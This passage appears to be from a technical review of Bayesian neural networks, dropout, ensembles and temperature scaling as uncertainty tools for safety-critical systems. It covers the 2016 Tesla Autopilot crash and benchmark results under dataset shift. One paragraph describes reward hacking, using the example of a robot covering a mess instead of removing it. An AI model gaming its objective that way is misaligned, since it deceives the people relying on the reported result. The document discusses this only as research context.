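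Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian is still disputed. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025), on models of forces between atoms, describes the spread of an ensemble as practical but heuristic. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that deep ensembles are "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method". Much of the disagreement is about the word "Bayesian". Both sides accept that an ensemble samples several good solutions and that it isn't guaranteed to weight them correctly. Wilson's reading is a reasonable account of why averaging helps. But ensembles work without anyone choosing a prior or computing a posterior, so their success is poor evidence that those parts of the Bayesian programme were worth the effort.

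### What the methods cost on small networks

For the networks in these experiments, the extra compute and memory were modest. Five copies of a two-million-weight network fit easily on one graphics card. But an ensemble's memory use and passes per prediction both grow in proportion to the number of networks in it, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, and a fivefold increase matters much more for a large language model. The figures in the table are relative to an ordinary network trained once.

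| Method | Training cost | Weights stored | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bayes by Backprop | About twice the time per step of dropout training | 2 (fewer after pruning) | One per draw of the weights; 2 in the mushroom task |
| MC dropout | Same as ordinary dropout training | 1 | $T$: about 10 for a rough estimate, 100 to 1,000 in the original plots |
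| Deep ensemble | $M$, usually 5, which can run in parallel | $M$ | $M$ |

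## 2016–2018: The case for Bayesian deep learning as a safety tool

The inventors of MC dropout also argued that it could help prevent accidents. In the 2016 thesis, Gal suggested that uncertainty estimates matter most in systems whose decisions affect human life. For example, a program that looks for cancer in MRI scans may make an unreasonable suggestion when it encounters a structure absent from its training data, and this could bias even an expert's reading of the scan. If the program also reported its confidence, the expert would know when it was "essentially guessing at random".

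In a self-driving car, neural networks often turn camera images into a description of the scene, and fixed rules then choose an action. One of Gal's examples is a rule against steering left when a cyclist is on the left, which doesn't help if the network fails to detect the cyclist. Gal was also concerned about critical systems, from nuclear power plants to high-frequency trading. Engineers can formally verify a rule-based program before deployment, but Gal saw no equivalent for a learned one. The alternative was to treat uncertain outputs as special cases while the system runs.

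Gal meant something narrower by AI safety than many researchers did. The thesis dealt with networks that learn from labelled examples and then give a wrong output for some input. Gal distinguished this from reward hacking, one of five research problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits a flaw in its objective. For example, a robot rewarded for a clean office might cover up a mess instead of removing it. Better uncertainty estimates would not prevent this, since the robot may have identified the mess correctly.

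That is very close to another of the five problems, robustness to dataset shift. Amodei and colleagues assumed that a deployed model would have few or no labels to show how well it was doing. They wanted the model to perform well often, and to give a warning when it was performing badly so that the system could act cautiously or ask a person. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. They were especially concerned about silent failures, such as a wrong diagnosis made so confidently that nobody checks the scan.

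Amodei and colleagues also reviewed many methods other than Bayesian networks. One method gives more weight to training examples of a kind that is more common in use than in training. If snow appears in 1% of the training images but 20% of the images that a car meets, each snowy training image counts 20 times. This works only if the relation between images and labels stays the same, which nobody can test without new labels. They also proposed an experiment: train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset, then try to make its output calibrated, even if inaccurate, on noisy and accented speech. They thought a single method that could do this across many tasks would inspire confidence.

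### The Florida crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph into the side of a trailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls steering and speed. Advocates of Bayesian deep learning repeatedly cited this crash as a reason to use the method. In their account, a vision component mistook the white side of the trailer for bright sky, and the error passed to the components that planned the car's motion. Gal suggested that a network that reported its uncertainty about whether a region was sky or vehicle could alert the driver to take over. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, wrote that if the system had assigned high uncertainty to its wrong prediction, it might have been able to make better decisions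 and "likely avoid disaster". They made the same argument about an image classifier that had labelled two African Americans as gorillas.

Both works cite an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, but NHTSA's technical explanation differs from theirs. According to its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), Tesla had designed its automatic emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions. The camera and the radar had to agree before the car would brake. The camera's classifier relied on a large dataset of images of the backs of vehicles, and the radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road matched neither. NHTSA found no defect in Tesla's system, and none of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed had designed their braking systems to handle crossing traffic in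 models up to 2016.

This partly supports the Bayesian argument. The side of a trailer should produce high epistemic uncertainty in a classifier trained on the backs of vehicles, because the input is unfamiliar. But that signal alone would probably not have stopped the car. The system also required confirmation from the radar, and NHTSA noted that manufacturers designed their classifiers to avoid braking when nothing was there. Engineers would also have had to redesign the braking rules to use an uncertain reading.

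### Passing probabilities through a driving system

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a redesign. It divided the software into a perception component, which identifies objects and their positions; a prediction component, which anticipates how those objects will move; and a decision component, which plans the car's own motion. Each component would pass probability distributions to the next, and only the final command to the steering and brakes would have to be definite.

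In their main example, a self-driving car approaches an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception component detects the oncoming car, but fails to recognise that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. Suppose that perception nevertheless gives a 10% probability that the car is in the turning lane, that half of the cars in that lane turn across oncoming traffic, and that no other cars do. The prediction component then gives a 5% chance of a turn. If a crash has a cost of 1,000 and braking has a cost of 10, the expected costs are

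$$\text{drive on: } 0.05 \times 1000 = 50, \qquad \text{brake: } 10,$$

so the car should brake. If perception instead passed on only its most probable label, "not in the turning lane", the prediction would be "not turning". Driving on would then appear to cost nothing, and the car would not brake. With these costs, braking is better whenever the chance of a turn is above 1%, but a hard yes-or-no label hides any chance below 50%.

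However, an ordinary classifier also outputs probabilities, and engineers could pass its 10% estimate down the pipeline too. The example therefore supports passing on probabilities, but it favours a Bayesian network only if its probabilities are more accurate, particularly in unfamiliar scenes. Overconfidence would make the rule fail here too. If the system reported a 0.5% chance of a turn, the calculated expected loss from driving on would be only 5, and the car would not brake.

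McAllister and colleagues also considered ensembles, but argued that their uncertainties might not combine meaningfully across many components. They preferred to make every component Bayesian, so that engineers could train the whole system together. A Bayesian decision component could also choose actions that reduce its uncertainty, such as moving to get a better view.

Much of this was a research agenda. They knew of no work on prediction components that accept uncertain inputs. One possibility was to weight each detected object by the probability that it exists and spread it over its possible locations, but they expected this to be extremely difficult in real time. They also warned that every component would add its own approximation errors, and how those errors accumulate was an open question.

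### Four premises

Together, these works make an argument that depends on four premises:

1. A Bayesian network's uncertainty rises when an input is unfamiliar.
2. It still rises when a cheap approximation replaces the exact posterior.
3. The system has something safe to do when uncertainty is high.
4. The harm prevented is worth the extra computation and the false alarms.

Kendall and Gal provided some of the most direct early evidence that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images, even when the Bayesian inference is approximate. They measured epistemic uncertainty with 50 passes of MC dropout. For aleatoric uncertainty, they had the network predict a variance for each pixel, much as the members of a deep ensemble do. For one task, estimating the distance to every point in a photograph, they trained networks on all or part of Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes, and tested them on other Make3D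 images and on photographs of rooms.

| Training data | Test images | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | Rooms | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | Rooms | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Epistemic variance fell as the training set grew and rose when the networks saw rooms, while aleatoric variance changed much less, as the theory predicts. But the network trained on all the data had lower epistemic variance on rooms (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar outdoor scenes (7.73). The same variance can therefore mean different things in different networks, and engineers would need to choose a new threshold for each one. The figures are also averages over every pixel in a test set, so they do not show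 how reliably a threshold would catch a single strange image.

A second task, labelling every pixel in street scenes as road, car, tree and so on, gave a less clear result. When the network was given images of rooms instead of streets, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, from 0.00136 to 0.0118. Its aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, even though Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. So the aleatoric measure, which does not require repeated passes through the network, would have given some warning too. On ordinary test images, the two measures also performed similarly at ranking pixels by how likely the network was to label them correctly.

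Other early results were encouraging. Gal describes work by Alex Kendall and Roberto Cipolla, who used MC dropout to estimate a car's position from a photograph. The model's uncertainty correlated with the error in position and grew with distance from the training images.

### Caveats about the approximation

Gal warned in his thesis that MC dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated. A standard deviation of 5 is very high if almost all inputs in a validation set have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15. Gal therefore suggested ranking each new input's uncertainty against those of the validation set. Networks can be compared using this ranking, but it does not provide the probability of a crash, which a decision component needs.

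Variational methods also tend to underestimate uncertainty, because the KL divergence they minimise does little to penalise an approximation for missing regions where the posterior has probability. Gal acknowledged this in the thesis, but wrote that it did "not seem to be of real concern in practice". *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) later cited the same passage to support a warning that dropout "can severely underestimate model uncertainty", which could have "devastating results" in AI safety applications. Li and Gal were introducing a new training loss to reduce the problem, which gave them a reason to emphasise it. Still, the warning is hard to reconcile with the earlier reassurance, and anyone making a safety argument has to take the more pessimistic view seriously.

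McAllister and colleagues warned that existing approximations could underestimate uncertainty by treating too many quantities as independent. They also pointed out that the model itself could be wrong, for example if its prior gave high probability to incorrect models.

### Safe fallbacks and their cost

A warning prevents harm only if it leads to a useful response. Gal usually proposed handing the decision to a person, which is reasonable for a medical scan that can wait for a second opinion, but on a road there may be no time. Amodei and colleagues raised this problem and added that it may be unclear what to ask the person. They knew of nobody who had combined methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs with existing work on cautious fallback behaviour in uncertain situations.

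The Florida crash shows how weak a human fallback can be. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, but the driver did not brake or steer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and, in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), attributed it to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had allowed the driver to disengage for long periods. An early alarm might have helped, but only if it had regained the attention of a driver who had stopped watching the road and left enough time to react.

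MC dropout was also too slow for real-time use. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process one image, and they reported that 50 dropout passes often made such a network 50 times slower. At that rate, each image would take 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 74 mph travels about 250 metres. Gal had proposed running the passes in parallel, but he and Kendall found this difficult because the graphics card had limited memory. Networks with dropout only in their last few layers could avoid most of the slowdown, since only those layers need to run repeatedly. Although Kendall and Gal thought that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted the crash, they left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future research.

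Better accuracy also could not justify the extra computation needed to estimate epistemic uncertainty, so the case for it rested on safety. On the street scenes, Kendall and Gal scored the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100% as a perfect score. Adding epistemic uncertainty raised the score from 67.1% to 67.2%, while adding aleatoric uncertainty alone raised it to 67.4% with almost no extra computation.

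A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also makes the car brake more often for harmless ones. McAllister and colleagues noted that a car designed only to minimise collisions would never move.

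## 2016–2020: How the cheap approximations misstate uncertainty

The safety argument requires a network's uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs even when an approximation replaces the exact posterior. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers tested this on problems small enough to have a known right answer and found two failures. At a fixed dropout rate, the spread of MC dropout's predictions need not shrink as the network sees more data. And in networks with one hidden layer, neither dropout nor independent Gaussians over the weights can give much higher uncertainty in a gap between two groups of data than at the groups themselves. Gal co-wrote a reply to each objection.

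### Dropout and the amount of data

Ian Osband raised the problem of the fixed rate in a 2016 note, *Risk versus uncertainty in deep learning*. The smallest possible network is enough to show it. Suppose a network has one weight $m$ and outputs $m$ when dropout keeps its only unit and 0 when dropout removes it. The correct output is 2, the dropout rate is 0.5 and there is no weight decay. Training minimises the squared error averaged over the two cases:

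$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-2)^2.$$

The second term does not depend on $m$, so the best weight is 2. The trained network outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The loss is an average over examples, so the result is the same after ten examples or ten million. An exact Bayesian posterior, by contrast, narrows with more data. If each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is flat, the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000.

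Real networks spread the computation over many units, which makes the error less extreme but does not remove it. If a network sums the outputs of 100 such units, the best weights give a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.20. That standard deviation would be right after 25 examples. But it depends only on the number of units, the dropout rate and the target, so it is too low with fewer examples and too high with more.

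Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any architecture and any loss, copying every example in a dataset any number of times does not change the distribution of predictions if the dropout rate stays the same. They called the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data do not arrive as exact copies. They were also promoting a rival method, ensembles in which each member has its own fixed random function added to its output.

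Training on new data that don't duplicate existing examples can change a network's weights, and therefore the spread of its predictions. This is how Kendall and Gal could find that epistemic variance fell as their training set of outdoor photographs grew, but the approximation doesn't ensure that the variance falls by the right amount. For a safety engineer, this weakens the premise that the approximation still separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It also makes false alarms more likely, because a car's uncertainty estimate may stay high at a kind of junction it has encountered thousands of times.

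### Learning the dropout rate

In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall accepted the objection and thanked Osband for the discussions behind their work. They explained that a network with a fixed dropout rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far without losing its fit to the data, a problem they called a "degeneracy". Gal's thesis had already recommended lowering the rate as data accumulate, but comparing networks trained at many different rates took so much computation for large vision models that most people left the rate at 0.5.

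Their solution was to learn a rate $r$ for each layer during ordinary training. They went back to the variational objective and restored a term that had been safe to ignore while the rate was constant. For a layer with $K$ units and weights $M$, the penalty added to the average loss is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\,\lVert M\rVert^2 - K\,H(r)\right], \qquad H(r) = -r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

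The entropy $H(r)$ is largest at $r = 0.5$, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5, and more strongly in wider layers. Dividing by the number of examples $N$ weakens the pull as data accumulate. The loss on the data then dominates and pushes the rate down, because dropping units makes predictions worse.

One obstacle remained: a unit is either dropped or kept, so a small change in $r$ has no gradient to follow. Gal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice with

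$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and the sigmoid squashes its input into the same range. With a small $t$, such as 0.1, $z$ is usually close to 1 (drop the unit) or 0 (keep it), but it changes smoothly with $r$. As in Bayes by Backprop, the randomness is now separate from the quantity to be learned. The whole method took about 20 lines of code.

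Gal and colleagues tested learned dropout rates on noisy points along a straight line, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the learned rates dropped from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. In a simulation, an agent balancing a pendulum on a cart also became less uncertain as it gathered experience, and it earned as much reward as with a carefully chosen fixed rate. The researchers thought a fixed rate could explain why an earlier dropout agent had kept exploring for too long.

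So the spread now shrinks, but it may shrink at the wrong speed, as in the one-weight network with noise of standard deviation 1 and a Gaussian prior of the same width. Under their objective, the best weight for this network is $2N/(N+1)$, and the best rate satisfies $\ln\frac{1-r}{r} = \frac{2N^2}{N+1}$. The table gives the resulting standard deviations. The fixed-rate column includes the weight decay that Gal and Ghahramani's formula prescribes for this prior.

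| Examples | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.5 | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 | Practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | Practically 0 |

At a fixed dropout rate, the uncertainty grows with more data, because the prescribed weight decay gets weaker and the weight gets larger. With a learned rate, the uncertainty almost vanishes after ten examples, because dropout allows the weight only two values, zero and its trained value, and ten observations near 2 practically rule out zero. Dropout cannot represent the possibility that the right value is 1.8 or 2.2. In a wide network, removing one unit does little harm, so the learned rate falls much more slowly, as it did in the straight-line test. How fast it falls therefore depends heavily on the network's size, whereas the exact calculation for this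 problem depends on the number of observations and their noise. Osband and colleagues also noted that the method comes with no guarantee about how quickly it converges or how far it is from exact inference.

Concrete dropout also gives up part of what made MC dropout attractive, because an already trained network has to be retrained with the new layers. The deeper doubt about whether dropout approximates a posterior at all remained. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout: Pitfalls and Fixes*, called dropout's variational objective ill-defined, although Hron had worked on concrete dropout and Ghahramani on MC dropout. Le Folgoc and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, warned medical imaging researchers against misusing dropout, which they described as "essentially non-Bayesian".

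### Gaps between familiar situations

Most demonstrations of Bayesian uncertainty used inputs far outside the training data, but inputs between two familiar groups can be just as dangerous. Suppose a carmaker trains a model of braking distance on data from summer roads at 25°C and winter roads at −10°C. At 0°C a road may have a film of wet ice, which can be more slippery than the roads in either group. Checking that the temperature is within the training range would not catch the problem, because 0°C is within it, so the warning should come from the model's own uncertainty.

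*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that standard benchmarks could not detect this kind of failure. Researchers usually chose test examples at random from the whole dataset, so most test examples were similar to some of the training examples. Foong and colleagues instead sorted each dataset by one input at a time and held out the middle third for testing. Variational inference with independent Gaussians had been among the best methods on the random splits, but with the middle third held out, it failed about as badly as an ordinary network on two datasets, one about the energy use of buildings and the other about the condition of ship engines.

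The linearised Laplace approximation avoided these catastrophic results. It is a variant of MacKay's method that treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the trained solution. But the computation it requires still grows with the cube of the number of weights.

### A theorem about one hidden layer

A longer study, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020), proved that for some networks the failure is unavoidable. The theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Every weight has its own independent Gaussian. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two inputs and $x_*$ a point on the straight line between them. Suppose that one of these conditions holds:

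- the line passes through the origin, and $x_*$ is closer to the origin than $x_1$ and $x_2$ are;
- the line crosses, at a right angle, the plane where one of the input variables is zero, and $x_*$ is closer to that plane than $x_1$ and $x_2$ are.

Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(x_1)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(x_2)].$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both groups of data, it can be at most 0.14 between them, however wide the gap. The conditions are less restrictive than they look, since engineers usually shift each input variable to average zero, which puts the origin in the middle of the data.

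The limit is stricter for MC dropout. If dropout does not apply to the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so on the line segment between two inputs it is at most the larger of the variances at the two ends.

A network with two hidden units and a constant shows why:

$$f(x) = b + w_1\max(0, x) + w_2\max(0, -x).$$

Suppose the data are at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. At $x = 0$ the output is $b$, so the network can be uncertain there only if $b$ is uncertain. At $x = 1$ the output is $b + w_1$. If $b$ and $w_1$ are independent, the variance of this output is $\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(w_1)$, which is at least as large as the variance at $x = 0$. The exact posterior can avoid this by correlating $w_1$ and $w_2$ with $b$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ fall whenever $b$ rises, the changes cancel at the data and leave all of the uncertainty in the gap between them.

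The full proof follows the same idea. With the first layer's weights fixed, the variance is a sum of terms $\mathrm{Var}(w_i)\max(0, a_i(x))^2$ plus a constant, where $a_i(x)$ is the input to unit $i$. Each term is flat on one side and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. The sum is therefore convex too and cannot have a bump in the middle, which proves the dropout case. Gaussian weights in the first layer add a second source of variance that is not convex. Foong and colleagues bounded it separately, which is why the Gaussian theorem needs the extra conditions and has a looser limit.

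A better optimiser or a different prior cannot help, because the theorem covers every distribution of this form. The alternative loss that Li and Gal had proposed for dropout networks cannot help either, because it can change which dropout distribution training produces but leaves the set of possible distributions the same.

To check that the approximation was at fault, Foong and colleagues compared both methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with the exact answer for an infinitely wide network, using two clusters of points in a plane. The two references agreed closely, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Their standard deviations reached roughly 9 and 10 in the plotted area, compared with about 1.2 for dropout and 0.4 for independent Gaussians. In this small problem, exact inference therefore produced the rise in uncertainty away from the data that the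 safety argument depends on, though whether it does so in large networks is a separate dispute. The theorem undermines the premise that an approximation that takes little computation preserves this behaviour.

### Deeper networks

The theorem does not extend to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers and enough units, both approximations can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as one likes. For independent Gaussians, the construction uses two units in the second layer, one for the desired mean and one for the desired standard deviation, which the network multiplies by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

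Even if a suitable distribution exists, training may not find it. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units on the two clusters, then compared the exact and approximate standard deviations at 300 points along a line through both. Between the clusters, both methods often gave a standard deviation at least ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. They also started training from a network that already had the right uncertainty in the gap. Further training on the usual objective removed that uncertainty, so the objective was at least partly responsible.

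They also tested whether the uncertainty helped decide which data to collect. A program started with five labelled examples from the ship-engine dataset and repeatedly requested the label of the example with the highest predictive variance. The table compares its test error after 50 requests with the error from choosing examples at random. A program that always predicted the average would score about 1.

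| Method | How it chose examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinite width | Highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Exact, infinite width | Random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Independent Gaussians | Highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Independent Gaussians | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | Highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
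| MC dropout | Random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With exact inference, choosing data by uncertainty cut the error to about a third of the error with random choice. With one hidden layer and either approximation, the error was several times higher than with random choice. The program using independent Gaussians never sampled the groups nearest the middle of the data. Dropout failed because its uncertainty stayed high in groups it had already sampled heavily, which resembles Osband's objection. Foong and colleagues had picked this dataset because they had seen the approximations fail on it, so the result shows that the problem can be serious on real data but not how common it is.

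### The argument from depth

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argued that independent Gaussians over the weights are much less restrictive in deep networks than researchers had assumed. Only the distribution over predictions matters in use, and a deep network can turn simple distributions over weights into complicated distributions over functions. Suppose two connections share a weight $u$, so that their strengths are $uv_1$ and $uv_2$. If $v_1$ is almost certainly 1 and $v_2$ almost certainly −1, then whenever $u$ rises, one strength rises and the other falls. The strengths are negatively correlated even though the weights are independent, so their changes can cancel in the network's predictions on the training data.

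"Liberty or Depth" (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) proved that in a network without nonlinear units, three layers of independently distributed weights are enough to allow correlations between any two of the overall input-to-output connections. It partially extended this result to nonlinear networks. It also proved that a network with two hidden layers can reproduce almost any distribution of predictions if it is wide enough, which strengthens the result of Foong and colleagues about means and variances. But the paper acknowledged that the required width might be enormous, and that the proof does not show that training will find the right distribution.

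Their most direct evidence came from networks with about 1,000 weights. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and fitted two Gaussians around a single peak, one with independent weights and one that allowed correlations between all of them. The independent version was much worse in shallow networks, but the difference almost disappeared in deeper ones. Simple and more elaborate approximations also had similar accuracy on ImageNet, although the simple one had about twice the calibration error in two of the three comparisons.

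The two groups agree about the mathematics and even about shallow networks. They disagree mainly because they measured different things. Farquhar and colleagues compared one Gaussian with another around a single peak, which does not show that either gives the right uncertainty where there are no data. Their image benchmarks also used test images similar to the training images. Foong and colleagues looked directly at predictions in a gap in the data, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know, but only for problems with a few numerical inputs. They said their results matter most for such problems. Few camera images with millions of pixels lie exactly between others, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

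Later results supported a view between the two positions. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022), a network with three hidden layers gave clearly higher uncertainty in the gap than a network with one, though still lower than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) obtained high uncertainty between the same two clusters by approximating the distribution over functions instead of weights. The gap problem is therefore a defect of particular approximations, but these were the ones people had adopted because they took little compute and were easy to use.

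Foong and colleagues warned that the mismatch "may possibly have adverse consequences" if people use Bayesian neural networks in safety-critical applications. They also left open how much of the methods' practical success comes from resembling the exact posterior. Farquhar and colleagues were more optimistic, but warned that if they were wrong, relying on these uncertainty estimates could lead to "accidents caused by overconfidence". They advised extreme caution about letting any critical decision depend on the estimates.

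## 2017–2022: Tests on shifted data and comparison with simpler methods

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large image classifier, so researchers could not check approximations against it as they had on small problems. Instead, they judged Bayesian methods by their predictions, including predictions on data unlike the training data, and compared them with simpler ways of getting better probabilities from an ordinary network.

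### Temperature scaling

By 2017, image classifiers had become much more accurate than those of earlier decades but also less well calibrated. One 110-layer network in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had a calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Once a network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, further training can reduce the loss just by making the network more confident. Late in training, such a network's test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its log-likelihood on the same test images got worse as it became more confident in its wrong answers.

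Temperature scaling corrects this without changing the weights. It divides all of the network's output scores $z_k$ by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If a two-class network gives scores of 4 and 0, the ordinary softmax assigns the first class a probability of 0.98. Dividing both scores by $T = 2$ gives 2 and 0, which lowers the probability to 0.88. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood on labelled data held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second. The same class keeps the highest score, so accuracy does not change.

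| Data | Network | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet | 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 3 layers | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters (text) | 3 layers | 0.9% | 0.9% |

One rival correction was itself Bayesian, averaging over many ways of grouping predictions into bins, each weighted by Bayes' rule. It left an error of 5.5% on CIFAR-100 and took about a thousand times as long as temperature scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the "simplest and most effective" way to calibrate a network after training.

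The method has two limitations that matter for safety. In a two-class problem, dividing by $T$ does not change the order of the predictions from least to most confident. A clinic that refers the least confident 20% of scans to a doctor would therefore refer the same scans with or without the method. The method also assumes that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the data in use. If a camera lens gets dirty after the engineers have fitted $T$, the method does not adjust $T$ for the changed images.

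### Corrupted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under dataset shift. They tested an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, MC dropout, variational inference with an independent Gaussian for every weight, and deep ensembles of ten networks. They also tried applying dropout and variational inference only to the last layer, which takes much less computation. Most of the team worked at Google, and one member, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had co-invented deep ensembles.

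For images, they trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet. They tested each network on 80 damaged copies of the test set, made with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. One of their main measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), added up over the classes. For two classes, giving the correct one a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better.

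The table gives medians over the damaged test sets. It also gives the upper quartile of the calibration error, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier | Calibration error | Upper quartile | ImageNet: Brier | Calibration error | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 12.7% | 28.8% | 0.733 | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 4.9% | 18.0% | 0.726 | 7.2% | 12.9% |
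| MC dropout | 0.349 | 3.4% | 17.4% | 0.754 | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 6.4% | 18.7% | no result | no result | no result |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.431 | 13.5% | 27.5% | 0.766 | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 0.667 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased, but ensembles held up best. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on clean and lightly damaged images and much less so on badly damaged ones, though still better than the ordinary network. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than temperature scaling, but its probabilities were less informative and its Brier score was worse than even the ordinary network's. The ImageNet Brier scores therefore don't support Ovadia and colleagues' conclusion that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling.

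Ensembles of up to 50 networks continued to improve, but as in the original experiments, five networks gave most of the gain.

The results on other kinds of data were similar, with some exceptions. One network predicted clicks on online advertisements from 37 million examples, and the researchers simulated shift by randomly replacing categories in the input. With temperature scaling, the median Brier score was slightly worse than with no correction (0.391 against 0.385). Ensembles were best until the researchers replaced more than 60% of the categories, after which MC dropout did better.

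In a test on bacterial DNA, even the best method fell far short of what a safety case needs. The networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and then received a mixture of those and 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Variational inference beyond MNIST

Variational inference did very well on one dataset, MNIST. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or moved them sideways by large amounts, it had a much better Brier score than any other method, including ensembles. It was the least accurate method on normal digits, but it was also the least often confidently wrong on distorted ones, as advocates of Bayesian networks had hoped.

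Variational inference did less well on larger problems. The researchers got it to work on CIFAR-10 only by applying it to one layer in each block of the network, removing batch normalisation (a standard component), changing the nonlinear units and tuning the starting values carefully. Even then, its median Brier score was worse than those of ensembles and dropout. They found it hard to get working on ImageNet at all and reported results only for the last-layer version, which was no better than an ordinary network. On the advertising data its median Brier score was 0.512, where lower is better. About a quarter of the advertisements got a click, so always predicting 25% would have scored about 0.375.

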